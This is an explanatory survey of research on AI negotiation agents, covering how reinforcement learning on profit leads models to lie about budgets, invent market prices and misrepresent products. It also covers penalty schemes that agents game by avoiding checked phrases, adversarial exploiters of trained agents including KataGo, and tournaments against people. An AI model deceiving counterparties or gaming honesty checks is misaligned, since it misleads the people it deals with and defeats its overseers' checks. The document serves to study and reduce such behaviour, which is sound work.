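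The judges disagreed widely about outright lies. In a sample of 640 conversations, GPT-5.2 gave sellers the score for outright lies 3 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GLM 5.2 and 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One of the researchers graded 20 of these conversations by hand and was stricter than all three models, giving the same score as Fable 56 per cent of the time and the same as GPT-5.2 only 27 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 may therefore miss many lies, but one person's grades for 20 conversations, most of them chosen because the judges disagreed, aren't enough to show how many.

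The biggest gap is that no larger model was trained. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored about 2 for honesty, much higher than the five models in the first experiment. Its bland messages revealed little and made few claims. Training lowered its score by 0.72 to about 1.3, roughly where the commercial models were without any profit training. Perhaps training taught a weak bargainer the ordinary bluffing that stronger models had already learned. We don't know whether a larger model would become still less honest. Every negotiation was also a single encounter, so we don't know what would happen in repeated dealings.

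Related experiments mostly found similar results. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a buyer to negotiate for second-hand goods advertised on Craigslist. The buyer learned to cite market prices for similar goods. It had no information about any, so it made some of them up. This is a clearer case of invention than the salt seller's "fair price".

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, using simulated customers' choices as feedback. They told the models to stay truthful. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent for Qwen and from 2.28 to as much as 2.60 per cent for Llama. The test covered about a thousand products, so Qwen's increase amounts to about five more such pitches. Training also brought Qwen no commercial benefit, as customers preferred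 the trained model's pitches to the original's just 50.1 per cent of the time. The abstract links a 6.3 per cent rise in sales to 14 per cent more misrepresentation, but the two figures come from versions of Llama trained by different methods.

### Penalties for falsehoods

If rewarding profit teaches an agent bad habits, the obvious remedy is to penalize them. *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tried this with an agent that sold fruit. The seller knew the quality of its apples, bananas and oranges and the profit on each, while the buyer knew only which fruit it liked. The seller's reward was 1 if the buyer chose the fruit that was best for the seller, 0 if it chose another fruit and −1 if it chose nothing. Which fruit was best for the seller depended partly on the buyer's satisfaction, since a happy customer might return.

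The researchers wrote a simple detector for false claims that a fruit was the best or the worst, and subtracted 2 points from the seller's score for each conversation containing one. Even an ideal sale made with such a lie would then score 1 − 2 = −1, no better than losing the customer. Across ten saved versions of the seller without the penalty, the detector found between 6 and 41 falsehoods in 423 conversations. With the penalty, it found none in eight versions and one in each of the other two.

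But the seller had mostly stopped making such claims, true or false. Some versions never produced the words "the best". Avoiding the phrase was the safest way to avoid the penalty, and the seller earned no reward for telling a useful truth. When the researchers added half a point for using such phrases, or halved the penalty, false claims returned in some versions. The detector also didn't cover vaguer claims. In a sample conversation without the penalty, a seller called its apples "very fresh and juicy" although its oranges were far better, which no rule about "best" and "worst" would have caught.

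A broader measure looks at what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had a seller persuade a buyer to visit a house with five features that the buyer couldn't see. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(error in the buyer's beliefs at the end − error at the start) / number of seller's messages,

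rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It catches misleading statements made of true words, and of the five measures they tried, it agreed best with human judgments of deception. They then trained versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward only (KTO) | 0.40 | 0.44 |
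| Trained for both (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Trained for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO and PPO are two training algorithms. Training a seller with PPO for both honesty and task performance cut misalignment by more than three quarters, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Something about the training itself probably lowered the reward, because the seller trained only to do well at the task scored just as badly. Between the two KTO sellers, adding honesty to the objective cut misalignment by a third with no measurable drop in task reward.

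In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent for the Chinese delivery company Meituan on simulated customers. Its reward combined completed sales with a compliance score that penalised breaches of regulations. Sales rose from 22.2 to 24.4 per cent of conversations, and the compliance score rose from 59.1 to 66.7. A rival training method reached 68.5 on compliance but only 22.5 per cent on sales. However, an agent can comply with regulations without being honest. The agent's "identity detection rate", apparently how often customers noticed that they were talking to a machine, fell from 10.6 to 6.1 per cent, which the researchers count as an improvement.

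A company may also gain if its agent denies customers what they are owed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that an agent knows what a customer is entitled to, so a false denial can't be an innocent mistake. Training for honesty reduced such lies even when the agent had an incentive to tell them.

Another option is to change the market instead of the model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that untrained models writing competitive product listings invented 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added, even under instructions to be honest. The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating by

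*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the rate of customer complaints, *r* the current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* the strength of the penalty. The allowance *τ*, about 7.5 per cent, protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. The term *λr* punishes highly rated merchants more, because customers check their claims less. Merchants invented far less once a falling rating cost them sales, but only when the software also prompted them to reconsider their behavior after each fall. Stating the rule in advance did not produce the same reasoning.

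### The cost in profit

None of these experiments compares the earnings of the same price bargainer trained with and without an honesty penalty. Liao and colleagues, for instance, give no profit figure for their penalised fruit seller. Any estimate of how much the penalty reduces earnings must rely on other evidence.

*PieArena* (2026), which ranks language models as negotiators, finds that models that lie more than their opponents tend to win more. A one-unit difference in the lie rate is associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points of the surplus. If the rate runs from 0 to 1, one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, so a model would lose little by being honest. The comparison can't establish that lying causes the gain, because a model may lie more and bargain better for unrelated reasons.

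The Edinburgh test without messages gives a rough upper limit on how much one agent, the CISPO buyer, gained by lying. Its messages, true and false together, improved its prices by about 20 per cent of the surplus, and honest persuasion presumably accounted for some of that. Honesty would probably reduce profit more when the truth itself would put a customer off. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tests such a case, in which a buyer has heard a rumour about a product's real drawback and questions the salesperson about it three times.

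A penalty only for false statements about the budget would be easy to try on a buyer that haggles only over price. The training software already has the budget and deducts points for offers above it, so it could deduct points for these statements too. The cologne buyer would have lost points for saying "I can go no higher," but it could still have opened at $10 and refused to reveal its maximum. Those two tactics probably saved it more money than the lie did.

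## Sellers tested on unfamiliar buyers, and how a learned bargainer can be exploited

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained lost almost half its reward against a seller it hadn't practiced with. A seller that had studied the buyer's habits might have reduced its reward further, and game theory offers a way to measure by how much.

### Best response and exploitability

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy *π* and its counterparty follows a policy *ρ*. Write *u*(*π*, *ρ*) for the agent's average gain and *v*(*π*, *ρ*) for the counterparty's. A best response to *π* is a policy *β* that makes the counterparty's gain as large as possible. Compared with ordinary bargaining *ρ*, switching to *β* earns the counterparty an extra

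*v*(*π*, *β*) − *v*(*π*, *ρ*)

and costs the agent's principal

*u*(*π*, *ρ*) − *u*(*π*, *β*).

In poker or Go, an exploiter gains exactly what its victim loses, so researchers can describe both with one number, the policy's exploitability. In bargaining, the gain and the loss can differ because a failed deal hurts both sides. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), which trains programs against a series of exploiters, notes the same difference between two classic games. The exploiter's gain equals the victim's loss in matching pennies, where one player wins the other's coin, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can end up worse off.

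Suppose an AI agent is selling a used bicycle and would accept as little as $100, while buyers would pay up to $200. The agent practiced with partners that also made concessions, and it learned to ask for $200 and lower its price by $10 each round. It sells to anyone who meets its current price, and the talks end after round ten.

| Buyer | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
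| Bids $100 and goes up by $10 a round | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Waits until round ten | $110 | $10 | $90 |
| Never agrees | No deal | $0 | $0 |

Waiting is the buyer's best response. It earns the buyer $40 more than ordinary haggling and costs the seller the same amount. Never agreeing would cost the seller another $10, but the buyer would lose the $90 it could have earned by waiting.

A bargaining agent is more usefully tested against an opponent that seeks its own profit than against the one that leaves the agent worst off. Worst-case testing makes sense for a Go program, but in bargaining the worst opponent is always one that refuses every offer, and every agent that keeps to its limits scores zero against it. When a contract has several terms, a profit-seeking opponent can also cost the agent more than it gains, for instance by insisting on next-day delivery that is worth $5 to the buyer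 and costs the seller $30.

The seller could protect itself by stopping at $150. The patient buyer would rather pay that than go without, but the seller would lose every customer whose limit is $140. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proves that no policy is best against every opponent in a single round of the two negotiation games it studies. An agent might learn about its opponent over repeated dealings, but results mostly stayed flat when the researchers had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times with the earlier conversations in view.

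The waiting buyer has to know or guess the seller's schedule. Someone selling one bicycle reveals little about theirs, but a company may run the same agent in thousands of negotiations, and a regular customer could work out the agent's patterns.

Some commercial models already lose much of the surplus by conceding quickly. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and kept only 24 per cent of the surplus in its deals, the lowest share of the five models. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost and took 88 per cent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 68 per cent from a copy of itself. Nobody had trained o3 to beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a seller trained to do so could perhaps take even more.

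Researchers estimate a best response by freezing the agent and training an opponent against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Because the frozen program no longer learns, its opponent faces an ordinary one-player problem, and a small network is enough. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same method on a two-player game and found that a policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all policies from methods that train two players.

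Training an opponent to exploit an agent gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because a better opponent might succeed where the trained one fails. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes this limit for its exploiters, which were trained for Diplomacy without conversation.

### Four sellers and two new buyers

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, October 2026) tested sellers on buyers they had never encountered. Tabacof and Joglekar work at Fin AI Research, part of a company that sells customer-service AI. They used GRPO to train four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open model, with 2.3 to 31 billion effective parameters.

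The sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms. A car contract, for example, covers the price, the interior, a service plan and accessories. The two sides want opposite things on some terms, but on others each has its own preferences, so they can trade concessions. Neither side knows how much the other cares about each term. The seller's score runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and a failed negotiation scores −0.3.

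During training, the buyer was GPT-5.4-mini four times out of five and GPT-5.5 otherwise. The test buyers were GPT-5.6-Terra, a later model from the same family, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Every seller negotiated with both test buyers over the same 64 draws of the two sides' preferences in each of nine kinds of business, for a total of 1,152 negotiations per seller.

The researchers trained each model size at two learning rates, which set how much each update changes the model. They tested the sellers after 104 updates at the standard rate and after 56 at triple that rate.

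| Size (billions of parameters) | Untrained score | Gain at standard rate | Gain at triple rate | First messages naming terms, before and after triple-rate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 | 0.4% to 0.1% |
| 4.5 | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 | 4.4% to 20.7% |
| 12 | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 | 2.4% to 76.6% |
| 31 | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 | 26.0% to 99.7% |

The smallest model seemed unable to learn to negotiate at the standard learning rate because training hardly changed it. By Tabacof and Joglekar's measure, it moved less than a fifth as far from its starting point as the largest model did. Tripling the rate gave it a clear gain in about half as many updates. For the two larger models, the final scores at the two rates were too close to tell apart.

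The steady rise with model size at the standard rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained each seller only once and the two smaller models have a different internal design from the two larger ones.

The 12-billion-parameter seller trained at the triple rate scored 0.601. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504 in the same role, without any training for the game. The trained seller's score is good for a model that runs on a single graphics card, although it was already about level with both models before its training.

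At the standard rate, the buyer lost about nine tenths of what the two larger sellers gained. At the triple rate, the buyer lost only about half of what the seller gained, so the two sides' combined score rose. None of the sellers had practiced selling used cars, and in that part of the test only two of the eight gains were clearly above zero. With 128 negotiations per seller, however, the test could easily have missed real gains.

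The two larger sellers also learned to open differently. The seller always speaks first, and after training at the triple rate these models usually named six or seven terms in that first message, about 70 per cent of the contract. These openings would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had agreed to them, but the deals that followed scored about 0.13 less.

This anchors the whole contract, because terms that either side names stay on a shared list until somebody changes them. A buyer who is busy arguing about the price may leave the other terms alone. Tabacof and Joglekar report that *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) had found that deals between untrained language models tend to follow the opening anchor.

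It is unclear whether the openings caused the gains. The 4.5-billion seller gained the most at the triple rate but named terms at the start only a fifth of the time. Tabacof and Joglekar also didn't test a scripted seller that names one offer and waits for the buyer to accept it. If such a script did nearly as well, much of what the larger sellers learned might be a single move that a buyer could defeat by ignoring the first offer.

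### The small seller that fitted one buyer

Tabacof and Joglekar trained another copy of the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. It scored 0.050 more than the untrained model, which looks better than the 0.037 gain at triple the standard rate. The scores against each buyer, calculated from the reported averages and gaps, look quite different.

| 2.3-billion seller | Against GPT-5.6-Terra | Against Claude Sonnet 5 | Average |
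|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Triple rate | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Ten times the rate | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The seller gained 0.112 against the buyer from the same family as its practice partners. Against the other buyer it lost 0.012, which is small enough to be chance. Its average gain across the two was a respectable 0.050.

That average applies when half the buyers behave like Terra. If fewer than about 40 per cent do, the triple-rate seller is the better choice. If all the buyers behave like Sonnet 5, the principal gains nothing from the faster training.

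The seller had become very stubborn. In the negotiations that failed, it repeated one kind of refusal for all twelve of its turns. Its deal rate fell from 94 to 88 per cent, while its average score in the deals it made rose from 0.47 to 0.58. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the GPT buyers used in training rewarded this refusal to concede and that Sonnet 5 did not. With only one test buyer from each family, they can't tell whether the difference comes from the model families or just these two models. Similarly, reinforcement learning raised the scores of Facebook's 2017 agents against a familiar partner but lowered them against people.

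Its writing had also become worse. Over half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 92 per cent contained a stray piece of the code it used to submit offers. Sometimes it sent the buyer a template without filling in the blank for its own specialty.

Tabacof and Joglekar recommend testing sellers against more than one family of buyers, which exposed the problem here. Measuring how much training had changed the model would not have exposed it, because the 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the triple rate changed more and did equally well against both buyers. Testing against several families finds sellers that depend on their practice partners' quirks, but it doesn't show what a buyer could do after deliberately looking for a seller's weak points, since neither test buyer was trying to find any.

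### When no deal scores below the worst deal

The training reward was

outcome − 0.05 × (share of the seller's messages in the wrong format) − 0.05 × (rounds after the ninth) / 3,

where the outcome is the contract's score or, if the talks fail, −0.3. Even the seller's worst possible contract scores 0, so any deal beats none. Tabacof and Joglekar say plainly that the seller in their game has no outside option. Most real sellers have one, even if it is only keeping the goods.

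A stubborn buyer could probably take advantage of this. That is an inference from the reward, because the researchers didn't test such a buyer. Suppose the buyer keeps repeating an offer worth 0.1 to the seller. The seller could accept, or hold out for a contract worth 0.5 and risk getting nothing. If the buyer gives in with probability *q*, holding out scores on average

0.5*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*),

which is more than 0.1 only if *q* is above 50 per cent. If a failed negotiation scored 0, holding out would be worthwhile whenever *q* was above 20 per cent. And if the seller's principal had another customer whose contract was worth 0.3, the seller should never accept 0.1 at all. The penalty therefore favors giving in to a buyer whom a sensible seller would resist, and the small charge for long negotiations adds to the pressure.

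The evidence on whether trained sellers would give in is mixed. The 31-billion-parameter seller reached a deal in nearly every negotiation, but it had also done so before training. The stubborn small seller did not concede under the same penalty, so a model doesn't always learn what its reward favors. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained held out against an unyielding seller, but its training had scored walking away as 0.

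Bergemann and colleagues used a reward with a milder version of the same flaw, and their 8-billion-parameter seller made more loss-making sales after reinforcement learning. Their 14-billion-parameter seller made such sales in at most 0.25 per cent of negotiations where no price was acceptable to both sides, at every stage of training and against both buyers. A more capable model may therefore avoid loss-making sales even when the reward gives it little incentive to do so.

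This seems straightforward to fix. Instead of −0.3, a failed negotiation could score whatever the principal would get elsewhere. That figure would vary between practice negotiations and appear in the seller's instructions. Testing the seller against a scripted buyer that repeats one poor offer until the last round would then show whether the seller had learned to walk away.

### Choosing an agent when others choose theirs

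How well an agent negotiates depends on which agents it faces, so principals choosing between agents are playing a kind of game. In 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan analysed language models this way in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They had the models divide up items that each side valued differently and estimated how well each model did against the others. They then used these results to build a larger game in which each principal picks a model. They looked for the game's equilibria, which are mixes of models where no principal would do better by switching to another model on the list.

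An invented example shows what this kind of analysis can reveal. Suppose principals can send either a hard bargainer or a soft one to divide $100. Two soft bargainers get $50 each. A hard one takes $80 from a soft one and leaves it $20, and two hard ones fail to agree. If everyone else sends a soft bargainer, sending a hard one pays. As hard bargainers spread, they meet each other more often, and the two kinds earn the same when 60 per cent are hard:

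0.4 × 80 = 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32.

No principal can now gain by switching, but each earns $32 on average, compared with the $50 each would get if they all used soft bargainers. More than a third of the negotiations fail. An agent that is hard to exploit in this sense can still serve its principal poorly.

The same method can include simple rules and trained policies as well as language models. But an equilibrium protects only against the agents on the list. If the list omits the buyer who waits until round ten, the bicycle seller may look safe even if that buyer can exploit it.

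### Practice against a growing population

One way to lengthen the list of opponents is to keep training new ones. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Facebook's game of books, hats and balls, with agents that exchanged offers but no sentences. They began with a simple policy and trained a best response to it. They then worked out how the policies collected so far did against one another, chose a mixture of them as the next opponent, trained a best response to that mixture and added the new policy to the collection. Researchers can repeat these steps for as many rounds as they like.

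During a negotiation, the resulting agent estimates what the other side values and which known policy the other side resembles. The agent then simulates possible continuations before making an offer, whereas the bicycle seller follows a fixed schedule.

The researchers trained more than 100 of these agents, picked four for their playing styles, and compared those four with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The agents played 547 games with 129 people, who earned money for each point.

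| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6.50 | 5.86 |
| Competitive, first | 5.49 | 5.14 |
| Competitive, second | 5.54 | 6.00 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 |

Pairs of people averaged 6.93 points each. Only the fair agent and its human partners came close to the combined score of two people negotiating with each other, and most of the benefit went to the partners. A principal who cared only about points would have chosen the self-play agent, although its lead over the cooperative and fair agents was within the margin of error.

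Li and colleagues chose the two competitive agents because they earned the most in matches between agents, but they earned the least with people. This is the most awkward result for population training. The training used no human data, so the population may have contained few policies that bargain as people do. The cooperative agent also did somewhat worse with people than with other agents, and the researchers suggest it may have relied on conventions that only the agents shared.

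None of this measures how exploitable the agents are, because each person played each agent only once and had no chance to study its habits. Li and colleagues warn that their method can produce strategies that are hard to predict or explain and may not fit what users want. They recommend thorough testing, ideally by a third party, before anyone uses such agents.

### Opponents trained to win

The most thorough searches for exploits come from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. These opponents didn't play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders, mostly involving ring-shaped groups of stones whose danger it misjudged. The strategy also worked on other strong programs, and human experts could learn it.

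*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. After some more training, the attacker won 92 per cent of its games. Another attacker won 91 per cent by exploiting a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

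For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the attacks it had seen, but a newly trained attacker won 81 per cent of its games against it. Training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defender. Giving the defender more time to search before each move made this attack less effective. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and attackers beat that version too.

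Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. Bargaining agents trained against copies of themselves, or against one or two fixed partners, could have similar gaps. Training against known exploits should help agents resist them, but the Go results give little reason to expect that it will stop new ones.

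A bargaining agent has some protection that KataGo lacked, because a company can keep its agent private and limit how often a stranger negotiates with it. KataGo's attackers could consult a copy of it as often as they liked. Software can also enforce the principal's price limit, so that the agent can't be tricked into a loss-making deal. But the limit doesn't protect any of the surplus, and the patient bicycle buyer took 90 per cent of it without bringing the seller close to a loss.

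Among language models, the multi-buyer experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to a test of this kind, because the seller trained against copies of their earlier buyer. But some of the seller's gain came from finding the richest of the three buyers, and fixing the buyers' opening offers removed one of their main strengths. Training a seller against a single copy of the buyer, with no limit on how low that buyer can open, would give a cleaner estimate of how much a specialised opponent can win back.

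## Tournaments between AI negotiators, and matches against people

The agents in negotiation tournaments are mostly general-purpose language models that follow written instructions, called a prompt. People write tactics into the prompt and keep the ones that score well, without training the model itself to get good deals. Like reinforcement learning, this search favors whatever raises the score, so these agents are a useful comparison with trained ones, though they differ in that a principal can read the prompt.

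Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found that models told to act desperate could raise their payoffs by 20 per cent against GPT-4. One such buyer pleaded that "my funds are so limited" and offered 45 units of play money. In the basic version of the game, the buyer has 100. A person had asked for this pretence in the prompt, so anyone who read the prompt would know about it.

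### The MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held an online competition for negotiation prompts. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, report that 278 people from more than 40 countries took part and their 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations. Entrants practiced on the sale of a used lamp, saw how their agents did when bargaining over the sale of a table, and rewrote their prompts for the final round, in which the agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair.

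The organisers measured how much each agent won for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how satisfied the counterparty was and how quickly the talks ended. Entrants were therefore trying to improve more than the price, whereas the rice buyer's reward depended only on price.

GPT-4.5 read each prompt and scored it from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and separately for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own. The researchers then fitted the equation

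outcome = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × warmth + *β*₂ × dominance + error,

in which *β*₁ estimates how the outcome changes with warmth among agents that are equally dominant. For whether a deal was reached, they used a version suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More (*p* < 0.001) | Fewer |
| Value claimed when bargaining over price | More (*p* = 0.012) | More (*p* < 0.001) |
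| Points earned in contract talks | More (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference |
| Points earned in contract talks that ended in a deal | Fewer (*p* < 0.001) | More (*p* = 0.026) |
| Value created by both sides together | More (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference |
| Counterparty's satisfaction | Higher (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the trait had no effect. The paper's main text gives these values but not the effect sizes in points or money. With so many negotiations, even a small effect can have a tiny *p*-value, so an entrant can't learn from the table how much warmth is worth.

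Warmth seems to have helped because warm agents signed more contracts, although they got worse terms in them. In 2017, Facebook's most stubborn agent won more per deal when negotiating with people, but it failed to reach agreement too often.

The transcripts fit this explanation. Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, and both behaviors were correlated with reaching deals. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations tended to end without a deal. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

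However, entrants wrote their own prompts, so the researchers did not vary warmth alone. People who made their agents friendly may have written better prompts in other ways too. The satisfaction scores came from AI counterparties. In a separate check, such scores correlated moderately with people's own ratings (0.58).

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result to Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which "nice" programs did best at the prisoner's dilemma. The resemblance is loose, because Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to betray its partner, and his programs played the same partner many times. An agent in a single negotiation can thank its counterparty warmly and still mislead it.

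The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations was prompted to prepare before making offers. It worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities, and kept this reasoning hidden. It also ranked second for counterparty satisfaction. Some entrants had their agents try to extract the other agent's secrets through their messages. One of these agents was among the best at claiming value but among the worst for counterparty satisfaction.

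### When the models are unequal

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that on 5 December Yale highlighted research on bargaining between five leading AI models. The description matches the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale. Each model negotiated as both buyer and seller with every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 products. For negotiations in which a deal was possible, the table shows each model's share of the surplus in its deals multiplied by its deal rate.

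| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 55% |

Newer models had overtaken all five by December 2026, so the ranking is of little use for choosing an agent now. But the winner's style is still instructive, because o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles as well as the largest share of the surplus.

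The other sellers opened at about twice their cost, while o3 opened at about three times its cost. It then gave up an average of 55 per cent of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. If its cost were $100, it would open at $304 and, at that rate, ask for $192 and then $141. Dominant agents in the MIT competition had trouble closing deals, but opening with an extreme price and then making large concessions is different from staying firm throughout.

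Conceding quickly did not guarantee a deal either. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer but had the lowest deal rate, 86 per cent. Its share of the surplus was smallest, at 17 per cent, in the fifth of negotiations where the buyer's limit was lowest and there was usually less surplus to divide. It kept 30 per cent in the fifth where the limit was highest. The share o3 kept stayed between 44 and 50 per cent.

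All five models had the same instructions, which recommended an aggressive opening, so the differences came from the models. In a market where agents traded on behalf of employees, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

In 2025, Zhu, Pei and colleagues studied consumer purchases in which the buyer's and seller's AI agents differed in capability. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 per cent more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. That is $10 on a $500 purchase, or a fifth of the surplus if the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum are $50 apart.

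Breaking a budget can cost far more. In one example, a user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900, which was a discount but $400 over budget. Such failures seem rarer in the later models that *PieArena* tested. Most of its 13 models almost never accepted a deal worse than their outside option, though ERNIE-4.5 did so about 5 per cent of the time.

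### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tests whether a capable agent benefits from knowing its counterparty's priorities. The researchers used Qwen3-235B as both buyer and seller in negotiations over a car contract with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. They gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of what the other side cared about, and ran 100 negotiations under each condition.

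When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither had one. When both had lists, their combined score rose only from 1.10 to 1.15, on a scale where each side's ideal contract scores 1.

The model had understood the lists, since its written reasoning often named the other side's priorities early on. To see how it used them, the researchers compared each offer with the agent's previous one:

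concession = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

own gain = (1/*K*) Σ sign(*θ*) × Δ

Δ is the change in a term. The first sum covers the terms that the agent mentions in its reasoning as mattering to the other side, and *d* is 1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of that term and −1 if the agent thinks they want less. The second sum covers the *K* terms that matter most to the agent, and sign(*θ*) is the direction the agent wants each term to move.

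A seller who believes that the buyer wants quick delivery might shorten the delivery time by a fifth of the permitted range, a concession of 0.2. If the seller also raises the price by 0.15 of the range and leaves its other two main priorities unchanged, its own gain is 0.15 / 3, or 0.05. If it leaves the price unchanged too, it gains nothing in return for the faster delivery.

The agents often made concessions like this for too little in return. The researchers then required them to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient. The agreed price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much the two sides cared about each term.

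In the Edinburgh experiments with rice and soap, agents that knew both limits also earned less than agents that didn't. Bergemann and colleagues suggest a general cause: language models learn to be fluent and agreeable rather than to pursue a goal against resistance. If so, training can probably change this, at least when price is the only issue, since the cologne buyer came from the same Qwen3 family and learned to hold out.

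### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* matched GPT-5 against students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. In one exercise, the students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 per cent of the surplus. In half of the sessions, GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the negotiation and planned tactics for each round. Its average share was higher in those sessions, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

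GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its lead may partly reflect the role. Roles can matter a great deal. In its deals, o3 took 47 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 77 per cent as a seller. Having pairs of students bargain over the same property would show how much of GPT-5's lead came from skill.

In the second exercise, the two sides negotiated a job offer with several terms, and the researchers assigned the roles at random. The students, who had just been coached in how to trade concessions, took 53.8 per cent of the surplus, and GPT-5, using the planning software, took 46.2 per cent. With only 40 sessions, this difference could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to show that the two sides were equally good.

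In a similar job negotiation, the researchers measured what share of the possible joint gain each pair achieved. Pairs of students averaged 87 per cent. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96 per cent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80 per cent, or 90 with the planning software. Copies of one model may understand each other more easily than two strangers do, so these figures don't show how much a student and a model would achieve together.

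The researchers also had a language model judge how often agents lied when they negotiated with other models. Without the planning software, the rates ranged from about 11 per cent for Grok 4 to 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 34 per cent. Models often lied more when they negotiated only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50 per cent in those negotiations and 23 per cent in ones with several terms. *PieArena* plausibly suggests that this is because haggling over price relies on claims about costs and rival quotes that the other side can't check. These rates don't show how often GPT-5 lied to the students.

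A judge also scored each agent's reputation. Having a reputation one standard deviation better than the opponent's was associated with getting 1.8 percentage points less of the surplus, while lying one standard deviation more than the opponent was associated with getting 1.9 points more. A good reputation might make up for this if the same counterparty returned, but these were single negotiations.

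### People, language models and a calculating trader

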